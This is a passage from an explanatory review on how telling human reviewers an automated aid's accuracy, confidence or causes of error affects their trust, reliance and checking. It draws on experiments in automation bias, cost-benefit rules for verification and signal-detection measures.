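# Telling Human Reviewers How Reliable an Automated Aid Is and Why It Errs

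## What does telling a reviewer about an aid's reliability involve?

Many jobs now involve deciding whether to accept what a machine has produced. Prescribing software warns a doctor about a dose, a lending model recommends refusing a loan, or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task through many steps, such as browsing or writing code) proposes to send an email. The person who decides is the reviewer. The machine is an automated aid, a system that gives someone an answer, an alert or a proposed action that they may accept, check or reject.

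The people who run an automated aid often tell reviewers how accurate it is, how confident it is in a particular answer, or what causes its errors. Researchers have tested this kind of reliability disclosure in many experiments. Some disclosures brought people's use of an aid closer to what its reliability justified, while others made people trust the aid more and check it less.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, put students in Berlin in a situation like the reviewer's. The students played operators at a chemical plant, where containers arrived one after another at a control station. An alarm system lit red if a container's molecular weight seemed wrong and green if it seemed fine. The student could trust a red light and send the container for rework, let the container pass, or open a menu and check the raw data,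 which were always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the student could not work on a second task, ordering chemicals, that also earned points towards a cash bonus. In one group, nine out of ten red lights were false alarms.

What the student does at a red light depends partly on an attitude, and researchers keep the attitude and the action apart. Trust is the attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, their review of 2004, define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour: following the aid's output, often without checking it. (Alarm researchers use the word more narrowly. For them compliance means acting on an alert without checking it, and reliance means doing nothing while the alarm stays silent.)

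An aid's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases. A reviewer overrelies on the aid by accepting its wrong outputs and underrelies on it by rejecting its correct ones. Calibration is how closely the reviewer's estimate of the aid's reliability matches its actual reliability. A reviewer who thinks an aid is right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 97%, is poorly calibrated and trusts it too little.

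Automation bias is the habit of following an aid in place of one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes the aid's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software did not flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more of the errors than people who worked without alerts.

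### Accuracy, confidence and cause

An accuracy figure describes the aid's overall performance, such as being right in 97 of 100 test cases. The figure is the same for every case the reviewer sees, and it is reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble the test set. For example, an aid that reads clean scans well may do much worse on photographs. A single accuracy figure also combines missed problems with false alarms. Hit rates (the share of real problems that the aid flags) and predictive values (the chance that a flag, or the absence of one, is right) separate them.

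A confidence score is the aid's own stated probability that a particular output is correct. Likelihood alarms similarly grade each alert by how probable the problem is. Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* compared them with ordinary two-state alarms because, when two-state alarms are often false, operators tend either to ignore them, which harms safety, or to cross-check every one, which harms productivity.

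Telling a reviewer why an aid errs is different from giving a number. For example, knowing that the software misreads tables on crooked scans helps only a reviewer who can see which pages are crooked. The cause of an error is easy to confuse with the explanation of a recommendation, such as a list of the features that led a lending model to refuse an applicant. That list may not show why the model makes mistakes. In some experiments, explaining an aid's mistakes also raised people's trust in it.

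In their review, Lee and See distinguish information about an automated system's performance (what it does) from information about its process (how it works). They say that trust has functional specificity when it tracks particular functions of a system and not just the whole. An accuracy figure gives reviewers performance information with no functional specificity, while a cause of error gives them process information that may be very specific.

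### Why a trust rating is poor evidence of checking

Experimenters commonly ask participants to rate their trust in an aid, but a high rating does not necessarily mean that people have stopped checking its outputs. Lee and See list workload, operators' confidence in their own skill, and the effort of engaging the automation as other factors that affect whether people rely on it. A reviewer with forty cases left at five o'clock may distrust the aid and still approve its outputs without checking them.

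In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey tested how perceived reliability and trust relate to people's responses to alarms. Their 56 participants did the chemical-plant task with no way to check the alarms, in five groups whose red lights were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. How often people acted on a red light correlated at 0.65 with how reliable they thought the alarms were, but at only 0.35 with their rated trust. A further analysis found no sign that perceived reliability affected behaviour through trust. Trust was lowest in the 50% group, and even people whose alarms were right only 10% of the time reported more. Wiczorek and Manzey suspect that the trust ratings mostly reflected how predictable the alarms were. Each group had only ten to twelve people, and because nobody could check the alarms, the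 experiment gives evidence about when people follow an aid but no direct evidence about when they check it.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and also concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an aid appropriately. An earlier survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found several studies in which ratings did not match behaviour. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, asked 475 online respondents how often they would monitor various automated systems under heavy workload. Of the attitudes they measured, only those towards monitoring predicted the answers; a general propensity to trust machines did not. A weakness of the study is that respondents were answering about imagined situations.

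Trust is still relevant, given the correlation of 0.35. A rating taken close to the decision may predict reliance better than a general one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier findings that people's general propensity to trust does not predict reliance, so it uses the trust they reported at the end of the previous problem.

Behaviour is safer to measure, and one of several ways to do so is agreement, the share of the aid's outputs that the reviewer accepts. Total agreement is not very informative, so careful studies separate agreement with wrong advice (overreliance) from disagreement with right advice (underreliance). Studies need both because a warning that makes reviewers reject everything would look like a success if only overreliance were measured. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

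To measure switching, experimenters have people answer alone, then show them the advice, let them change their answer, and count how often they move to the aid's answer. For numerical estimates, they can use weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves toward the advice. Someone who first guesses a price of 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250 has moved halfway. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends it as a measure of reliance. Switching, too, can be good or bad. It helps when a person gives up a wrong answer for the aid's right one, but a reviewer is also there to keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Most of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure. Its drawback is that everyone has to do the task before seeing the advice, which many working reviewers never do.

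Rates of agreement and switching don't show whether reviewers checked the aid's output. A reviewer who accepts a correct output after ten minutes with the source documents leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" at once. Only a count of cross-checks separates them, and that requires a task with source material reviewers can open. Manzey and colleagues logged each use of the raw-data menu. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, treated how intensively people verified as the sign of automation bias and found that it influenced the quality of their decisions. Ordinary usage logs are a weak substitute. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of chatbot conversations show what users type next, but largely not what they believe or later decide.

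### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an aid less is not always worse. Merritt and colleagues note that definitions of complacency generally require monitoring below some normative rate, and that shifting attention away from a very reliable aid may be rational. Calling a reviewer complacent therefore requires knowing how much checking would have been right.

A simple rule supplies that. Suppose the reviewer believes that the aid is right on this case with probability p. A check costs c. If there is an error, a check finds it with probability s, and finding it avoids a loss L (after deducting the cost of the repair). The expected saving from a check is the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times the loss avoided. The reviewer should check when

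(1 − p) × s × L > c.

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses it to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task, weighing each one's rates of misses and false alarms by how bad each kind of error is and by the prior probability of failure.

Suppose a missed error wastes L = 100 minutes, a check catches a share s = 0.8 of errors, and each check takes c = 4 minutes. A reviewer who believes the aid is right 85% of the time expects each check to save 0.15 × 0.8 × 100 = 12 minutes, so they check everything. If they learn that the true figure is 97%, the expected saving drops to 0.03 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4 minutes, and they stop checking. The aid makes 3 errors in every 100 cases. The reviewer used to miss 0.6 of these on average and now misses all 3, so accurate information has multiplied missed errors by five.

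On these numbers, the reviewer is still right to stop checking, and the earlier caution rested on a false belief. Checking 100 cases costs 400 and prevents 2.4 errors, worth 240. The 0.6 errors that checking misses cost another 60, so the total cost is 460, compared with 300 for a reviewer who doesn't check.

With s and c unchanged, checking becomes worthwhile again once the loss from a missed error exceeds about 167. If the reviewer feels a loss of 100 while a patient or customer bears one of 1,000, then stopping is rational for the reviewer but wrong for everyone else. The 97% may also come from easier cases than the ones at hand. The break-even error rate here is 5%, so an aid that errs on 6% of the real workload is worth checking every time, but a reviewer who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice the higher rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on the time that AI saves,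 Lijo (2026) calculates how many audits are needed to justify stopping. After k audited outputs with no failure, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes 59 consecutive audits without a failure, which an aid with a true error rate of 3% would achieve only about one time in six.

The rule treats a check as all or nothing, though real checks vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that a light check finds the salient errors, while a deep one means recomputing the result or consulting an expert. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is a little less likely to find the error. If an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes, then checking is not worthwhile below an error rate of 5 / (600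 − 10), about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes a case for an aid that errs in 10% of cases and about 6 for one that errs in 3%, and with either aid about 0.85% of outputs still go out wrong. In this model, an accurate figure for a better aid lets reviewers work faster but does not reduce the errors that escape, unless the aid's error rate is below 0.85% and its outputs need no checking.

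In the model, understating an aid's error rate does far more harm than overstating it. Provided the aid errs often enough that the reviewer still checks a little, believing the error rate is a tenth of its true value leads to a loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes a case, counting the harm from the extra errors that escape. Believing it is ten times its true value leads to a loss of about 7 minutes. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers whose instructions stated explicit costs. When the instructions put the drafter's error rate at a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. That experiment used a single AI model and no people.

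People follow the rule loosely. In the chemical plant, a red light that is right 10% of the time leaves as much doubt as one that is right 90% of the time. Yet students whose alarms were mostly true often complied without checking, and students whose alarms were mostly false cross-checked nearly all of them. They apparently minded letting a bad container through more than reworking a good one, although the pay scheme penalized both mistakes equally. Almost doubling the time a check took reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task changed the pattern much more, and some students began to ignore alarms.

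When an aid acts in sequence, the loss also varies, since a mistake in an early step can spoil later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) simulated people who confirmed the steps of a multi-step task at random. Total time followed a U shape, because few confirmations led to long rollbacks and confirming nearly every step added heavy overhead. The whole calculation also assumes that somebody knows what a correct output is. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration makes sense for well-defined problems with a known right answer, a stable standard and fixed goals, and that researchers have extended it to decisions in medicine, law and finance without examining whether these conditions hold. Their objection is fair for an open-ended judgement, such as which treatment suits a patient's life, but much weaker for a wrong figure in a brief.

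### Checking more, or checking the right cases

An overall accuracy figure changes p for every case at once, so it can only raise or lower the amount of checking. It doesn't improve discrimination, the ability to tell the aid's right outputs from its wrong ones case by case.

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) show in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that reviewers can follow an AI equally often and still differ widely in accuracy. In their loan-review task, the AI's recommendation was right for 8 applications out of 12. A reviewer who follows 8 recommendations appears to rely on the AI exactly as much as they should. If those are the 8 right recommendations, the reviewer gets all 12 loans right. If the reviewer follows all 4 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the right ones, the score is 4 out of 12. The same rate of reliance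 can therefore produce anywhere from 33% to 100% accuracy.

The same holds for which cases the reviewer checks. If 10 of 100 cases contain errors and a check always catches an error, 20 random checks find 2 errors on average. If the reviewer can recognise a group of 20 cases, such as crooked scans, that contains 8 of the errors, checking that group finds all 8. With the earlier costs of 4 for a check and 100 for a missed error, the possible policies compare as follows.

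| Policy | Errors found | Cost of checks | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check 20 cases at random | 2 | 80 | 800 | 880 |
| Check all 100 cases | 10 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Check the 20 recognisable cases | 8 | 80 | 200 | 280 |

A reviewer who knows only that the aid is right 90% of the time does best to check everything. To reach the bottom row, they need a confidence score that is lower on the wrong outputs, or a cause of error that they can spot on the page. Applying the checking rule with a separate p for each group leads to the same conclusion. Checking is worthwhile in the recognisable cases, where the chance of an error is 40%, but not in the other 80, where it is 2.5%. However, if the tip is out of date and the recognisable group contains only one error, the targeted reviewer does worse than one who checks at random.

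*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of checks that take equal effort, one should start where a check lowers the error rate by the most percentage points, which is not necessarily where the error rate is highest. The proof concerns AI systems that verify other AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. The paper's model allows for shared failures, in which whatever misled the aid also misleads the verifier, and this can happen to a human reviewer too. If a scan is so bad that nobody can read the table, knowing that the aid fails on bad scans directs the reviewer to a case where looking harder at the scan will not help. The useful check is a call to whoever holds the original.

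## Does stating an overall accuracy figure change reliance?

The simplest way to tell reviewers how reliable an aid is is to give one overall accuracy figure, such as 90% correct in tests. Researchers have tried this for more than twenty years. In some experiments the figure changed how often people followed the aid, though usually by a small amount that shrank as they watched it work. In others it changed people's opinions of the aid but little else.

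### High ratings and low use

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University looked for a target on slides. Some had help from an automated aid and others from a human. In part of this work, half the participants learned after 200 slides how many errors the aid had made in total. This is equivalent to an accuracy figure, since 20 errors in 200 slides, for example, means the aid was right 90% of the time.

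The students rated automated aids above human ones, but their performance showed that they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. Overall, they tended to rely on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues explained the gap between ratings and behaviour by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, meaning they expect machines not to make mistakes. Someone with that expectation would rate machines highly in general but judge their errors harshly. The assumption fits the results, but a direct measurement of what the students expected would be stronger evidence.

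If people do think this way, 20 errors in 200 slides will sound like bad news about the aid, even to someone who made 40. It is more useful to compare the aid's record with one's own. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task a person is right in 70 cases out of 100, an aid is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, and the aid is right in 24 of those. A person who cannot tell which 24 does best to accept the aid's answer every time, which gives 80 right answers. Accepting it in only 30% of the disagreements gives 73.

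When a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The number of disagreements the aid gets right minus the number the person gets right therefore equals the difference between their total scores, whether or not their errors are related. So the important thing about the aid's accuracy figure is whether it is higher or lower than the person's own accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 85% of the time will turn down an aid that they correctly believe is right 80% of the time.

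Something like this may explain the results of He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. They started from a different idea, that people underuse accurate systems because they don't understand what an accuracy percentage means. In their main experiment, 281 people judged loan applications, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answers. Some were told nothing about the system's accuracy, some read that it was 75%, and some also read an analogy that explained the figure. In earlier work, people had solved medical problems better after reading analogies, such as one about how a car alarm protects against theft.

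Analogies meant to explain the accuracy figure did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. They had no significant effect on reliance even among people who were poor with numbers. A second experiment, in which each of 248 people saw analogies from several domains, gave the same result. When an analogy did explain the figure, some trust ratings improved, but reliance and performance did not.

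He and colleagues describe an older experiment in which an analogy changed people's impressions of risk without making those impressions more useful. People rated a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in 900 on a seven-point scale. With an analogy, the average rating fell from 3.5 to 2.5 for the larger risk and from 3.1 to 2.1 for the smaller. Both risks seemed milder, but the gap between their ratings was still 0.4.

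He and colleagues conclude that their participants probably understood the figure well enough and overestimated their own skill at judging loans. They cite earlier experiments in support, including one in which people could not judge their own accuracy at assessing risks, but present the idea as a direction for further study. An aid that is 75% accurate is also a weak test of what a figure can do, because a person who reads that figure has little reason to change anything. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite research that puts the critical level for an aid at about 70–75%, below which people may perform worse with it than without it. The only participant trait that clearly mattered was a general propensity to trust automated systems, which contributed both to trust in this system and to reliance on it.

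Showing people the system's workings more actively has not worked better so far. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise in a study of 234 participants, who used an AI system to judge whether online reviews came from real experience. The exercise did not make participants' estimates of the AI's performance more accurate or their reliance on it more appropriate.

### One figure for each of several aids

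Many reviewers supervise several aids at once, and a figure for one aid can affect how they treat the others. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) put people in charge of four simulated drones, each with software that classified targets as enemy or friendly. Participants could check the software's answers against the images. When one drone's software was inaccurate and participants had information about performance, they checked answers more often, spent longer on the images and made more mistakes overall. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always right.

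Walliser and colleagues use the term system-wide trust for when people form one attitude to a whole set of machines, which is the opposite of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. It wastes checks on drones that make no mistakes, just as checking cases at random does. The reviewer needs a separate accuracy figure for each drone and has to judge each drone by its own figure.

The effect appeared when an inaccurate drone was combined with performance information, so the result doesn't show whether the information or the drone's visible mistakes lowered trust in the other three drones. More verification isn't necessarily a fault either, because a reviewer who knows that one source is bad should check that source more.

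Zhang and colleagues found a related difficulty when people had to keep track of several aids. In their study, 36 students in Taiwan judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. An on-screen avatar suggested an answer, with a different avatar for each aid. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and participants got feedback on their performance after each trial. In the first experiment, they worked with one aid for a whole session of 400 trials, and they responded more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid. In the second, aids of differing reliability appeared in random order, and reliability affected performance less. Participants apparently found it harder to learn how reliable each avatar was when the avatars kept changing.

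The analysis left out four participants who scored below 50% on hard shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. Zhang and colleagues took such scores as a sign that these people were not engaging with the task. But someone who relied heavily on a good aid would also be expected to score this low, so the exclusion may have removed some of the people who overrelied most.

### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

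Reviewers who are told an aid's accuracy soon also see how it performs on their own cases. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy in three experiments with about 3,800 people in all. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict the outcomes of forty real speed dates. For each date, the worker read about the two people, including how one had rated the other on qualities such as intelligence and fun, and predicted whether the rater would want to meet the other again. The worker then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer. Workers got no feedback on individual dates, but after the first twenty they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's.

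In the first experiment, which had 1,994 participants, some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, and saw a reminder of the figure with every prediction. All of the figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out cases but made identical predictions on the forty dates in the experiment. The model was right on 80% of the first twenty dates for every group, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure.

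Before the feedback screen, people followed the model more if they had read a high accuracy figure. Almost all the clear differences were between the 90% and 95% groups and the other groups. People who read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who read no figure. He and colleagues report that workers without a figure ended up agreeing with the model in about 75% of cases and switched to its answer in about 30% of disagreements, while workers who read 90% or 95% agreed in about 80% of cases. Yin and colleagues report that the figure accounted for about 4% of the variation between people in agreement and 6% in switching.

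He and colleagues consider 80% agreement too low for a model with a stated accuracy of 95%. For yes-or-no tasks, the arithmetic supports this view even at the 80% accuracy that the model achieved on these dates, because a worker who was right less often than the model and could not tell where it was wrong would have done best to agree with it every time.

After the feedback screen, the effect of the stated figure fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, accounting for 0.7% of the variation in agreement and 1.4% of the variation in switching. Trust ratings showed the same pattern. The remaining effect was still statistically significant, so He and colleagues go too far when they describe the observed accuracy as cancelling out the stated one. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction, which could add up to more than the flat fee of $1.50, made no detectable difference at either stage.

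An observed accuracy of 80% doesn't flatly contradict any of the four stated figures, so Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments. In the second, with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the cases. The third, with 1,042 people, compared observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100% and widened the gap between the stated figures. The table gives the results for the second half of each experiment, after people had seen the feedback.

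| Model's accuracy in the first half | Stated figures compared | Did the stated figure still affect how often people followed the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | Yes, about a fifth as much as before |
| 55% | 60%, 90% | No detectable effect |
| 100% | 60%, 90% | Yes |
| 55%, 80% or 100% | 50%, 90% | Yes, after all three records |

The results conflict when the aid's observed accuracy was 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small for their sample to show an effect, since one appeared when the gap was 50% to 90%. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after a preregistered prediction had failed. In the third experiment, observed accuracy also affected reliance, whichever figure people had read. All participants saw the same predictions in the second half, and those who had seen the aid perform better in the first half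 followed them more.

If new cases resemble those in a large test, twenty of them should barely change the accuracy estimate. Adding 16 right answers out of 20 to a test score of 475 out of 500 lowers the estimate from 95% to 94.4%. If the new cases are different, the twenty are the better guide, and an extreme record can show that they are different. An aid that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 about once in 17,000 attempts, so a worker who had read 90% and then saw 11 out of 20, or 55%, had good reason to drop the stated figure.

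A worker who had read 60% and then saw a perfect score had just as much reason to disregard that figure, because an aid that is right 60% of the time would get 20 out of 20 only about once in 27,000 attempts. Yet these workers still followed the model less than those who had read 90%. So in the second experiment, the stated figure had a visible effect after a perfect record but not after a bad one. In the third experiment, the figures did affect reliance after a bad record, which makes the contrast less clear.

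Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed between the two halves. They considered whether people compare the model's record with its stated accuracy, their own accuracy with its stated accuracy, or their own accuracy with its record. The last comparison fitted the data best. People trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had also done much worse than its stated accuracy. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding is a conjecture, but it matches the comparison that helps people make accurate decisions in a yes-or-no task. It also suggests that the feedback screen helped partly because it showed workers their own score, which a briefing about an aid usually leaves out.

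The experiments provide no direct evidence about how people check a model's prediction, because workers had no source to consult about a speed date and could only weigh the prediction against their own judgment. The stakes were also low, and Yin and colleagues warn that a doctor making a life-or-death decision might respond differently.

### Which false figure lasts

Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) found an effect similar to that of the 60% figure, which persisted despite a perfect record, but their participants used an aid for much longer. Their Georgia Institute of Technology technical report, *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, came from a project with the farm-machinery maker Deere. In the last of its three studies, younger and older adults ran a simulated warehouse with an automated alert system, receiving packages and dispatching trucks. Subtle differences in how the system was described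 changed what participants expected of it, and therefore how much they depended on it. The effect lasted through some early successes and failures, then apparently disappeared with more use. By then participants were going by the errors the system made when it raised an alarm.

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Laura Barg-Walkow and Wendy Rogers tested the effect of false accuracy figures. They described the same automated aid as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, though it was right 75% of the time for everyone. Participants did two tasks at once, as people often do when they work with such aids. The researchers followed one group over two days and another over four.

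At the start, each group expected the reliability it had read about. After the first day, the 90% group's estimates no longer differed from the aid's actual reliability, but the 60% group's estimates stayed too low throughout both experiments. Even so, the groups differed little in how much they used the aid. Use generally stayed level or grew with experience, whichever figure people had read.

Zhang and colleagues add that, in this experiment, the group that read the correct figure of 75% also underestimated the aid, while the group that read the inflated figure ended up with the most accurate estimates.

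A low figure may persist because errors weigh more than successes. It can't be mainly that people ignored the aid and so never found out that it was good, because the 60% group used it about as much as the others. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people worked with a system that looked for faulty items on a fictional production line. Nobody told them how accurate it was, and they still settled on a level of trust that matched its accuracy, but its failures affected their trust more than its successes did. Someone who expects 90% accuracy notices the shortfall when every fourth case is an error, but to someone who expects 60%, each error seems to confirm the figure, while the extra successes pass without much notice.

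These findings don't justify overstating an aid's reliability. The inflated figure led to more accurate beliefs but hardly any difference in use, and only after people had worked with the aid for a day and could see its mistakes. Where mistakes are hard to see, nothing would correct the inflated figure. Lijo's model of checking also treats understating the error rate as a much worse mistake than overstating it, so the false figure that lasted longest in the warehouse, which understated the aid's reliability, is at least the safer one.

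### People tend to underestimate a good aid

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies, the earliest from 2001, in which people underestimated the reliability of an imperfect aid, as the 75% group did. They suggest that the perfect-automation schema may explain this. A person who expects no errors gives each one too much weight, lowers their estimate too far and becomes less willing to use the aid, even when they would do better with it. Overconfidence also reduces reliance. In research that Zhang and colleagues review, people were more likely to disregard automated advice when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the automation, and they showed a basic bias towards their own abilities.

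Yin's first experiment fits this pattern. The model was right on 80% of the dates, but workers given no accuracy figure followed it about as much as those told it was 60% or 70% accurate. If people start out underrating a good aid, a true figure will usually raise their opinion of it. This explains how honest disclosure can reduce checking, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who had underrated an accurate aid.

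People also react more to how obvious an error is than to how large it is. Zhang and colleagues report that failures on easy tasks damage trust and reliance more than failures on hard ones, because people notice them more. An aid that misreads a clear X-ray but reads a blurred one correctly will lose more trust than an equally accurate aid that does the reverse. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) is an experiment that varies how long people use a decision aid and how noticeable its errors are. It separates the calibration of people's estimates from their sensitivity, which is whether people give higher estimates to more reliable aids. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's 60% group was poorly calibrated, but their experiment could not measure sensitivity because every group used an equally reliable aid.

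Underestimation is common but not universal. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which over 400 people played an online game about drilling for oil. Each player had 25 clicks on a map of 1,024 squares, and each click revealed how much oil that square held. For most players, an AI system recommended where to click next. Its recommendations were of high, medium or low quality, and the players saw no accuracy figure. Their reliance, measured by how close they clicked to the recommended square, matched the system's quality well. In a survey afterwards, their stated willingness to accept the system was less sensitive to its quality than their clicks had been. They seem to have adjusted to a bad system without fully realising that it was bad.

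The game gave players the best possible conditions for learning, because each click immediately showed its result in the units they were trying to maximise. Most reviewers wait longer to find out whether an output was right, and many never find out.

### When the aid gets better or worse

An accuracy figure describes an aid at the time of its test, but the aid's reliability can change afterwards, and people's trust does not always follow. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated system. For one group the system's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, and for another it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust in the declining system started high and fell with its reliability, as it should, but trust in the improving system also fell. In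 a further experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose with it.

With two possible colours, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain once people have used such a system, and they advise introducing an aid only when it is reliable enough. The results with a 70% start suggest that the damage comes from a very poor start, though the experiments don't show where between 50% and 70% it begins.

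Perhaps the participants could not notice the improvement because nobody told them which answers were right. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the task with 80 people and showed the correct answer after every trial. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the system's reliability rose in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and fell in the same steps for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. Trust stayed flat in both groups, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability now that people could see the results. It was higher throughout in the group that started with the reliable system.

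Each group's system gave 225 right answers out of 300 overall, so the difference in trust came from the order of the good and bad stretches. People's scores followed the system's reliability, most strongly in the group that started with the good system. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign of complacency, because people who had formed a good first impression seem to have kept following the system as it got worse. But the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other, so following the system as it declined may have been sensible while it was still more accurate than guessing. They also suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but every participant got feedback, so that claim rests on a comparison with separate experiments.

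Giving people a running total would not have solved the problem. In the declining group, the system's accuracy over all 300 trials was 75%, but in the last 50 trials it was no better than chance. An overall figure needs a date and a description of the cases it covers, because an aid's accuracy can change. People can adjust when they know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated X-ray task in which an aid's reliability changed to 80% from either 100% or 60%. Participants revised their estimates, and those with high expectations were the most sensitive to the change. However, knowing how often an aid fails doesn't tell people which outputs are wrong. In an experiment by Merritt's group, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, people's revisions of perceived reliability and trust did not significantly predict how well they performed or how well they identified the aid's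 failures.

People in these experiments could learn something from twenty or fifty cases only because the aids made mistakes often. An aid that is right 97% of the time has a better than even chance of making no errors in its first 20 cases, and an aid that is right 90% of the time has about a one in eight chance. A reviewer who has seen 20 cases without an error therefore can't tell which of the two they have. In the earlier checking example, where the break-even error rate is 5%, checking is worthwhile for the 90% aid but not for the 97% aid. At this level of accuracy, a figure from a large, representative test gives reviewers information they would need hundreds of cases to learn from experience, and then only if somebody found out which of those cases were wrong.

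## Which measure of reliability should reviewers be given?

Overall accuracy combines false alarms and misses, but reviewers encounter them in different cases. A false alarm is flagged, while a miss looks like any other unflagged case. Knowing how often the aid is wrong about unflagged cases doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to check a flag.

### Five percentages from four counts

Suppose an aid looks for threats in photographs and sounds an alert when it finds one. An alert is a hit if the photograph contains a threat and a false alarm if it doesn't. Silence is a miss if the photograph contains a threat and a correct rejection if it doesn't. These terms come from signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or machine can pick out a signal from noise.

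In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) built an aid like this for an experiment at the University of Michigan. It ran for 50 trials, 15 of which contained a threat, and produced these counts.

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Aid sounds an alert | 13 hits | 11 false alarms |
| Aid stays silent | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections |

Five percentages follow from the four counts.

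| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy: how often is the aid right? | (13 + 24) / 50 | 74% |
| Hit rate: how many of the threats set off an alert? | 13 / 15 | 87% |
| Correct rejection rate: how many of the harmless trials passed in silence? | 24 / 35 | 69% |
| Positive predictive value: how many of the alerts were real? | 13 / 24 | 54% |
| Negative predictive value: how many of the silences were safe? | 24 / 26 | 92% |

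The hit rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both divide the same 13 hits. The hit rate divides them by a column total in the first table, the number of cases with a threat, and the positive predictive value divides them by a row total, the number of alarms. A reviewer knows whether the aid has sounded but is still trying to find out whether there is a threat, so only the predictive values start from what the reviewer knows.

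Overall accuracy is an average of the two predictive values, weighted by how often the aid gives an alert and how often it stays silent. Here it is 74%, which overstates the reliability of an alert and greatly understates the reliability of a silence.

### What the base rate does

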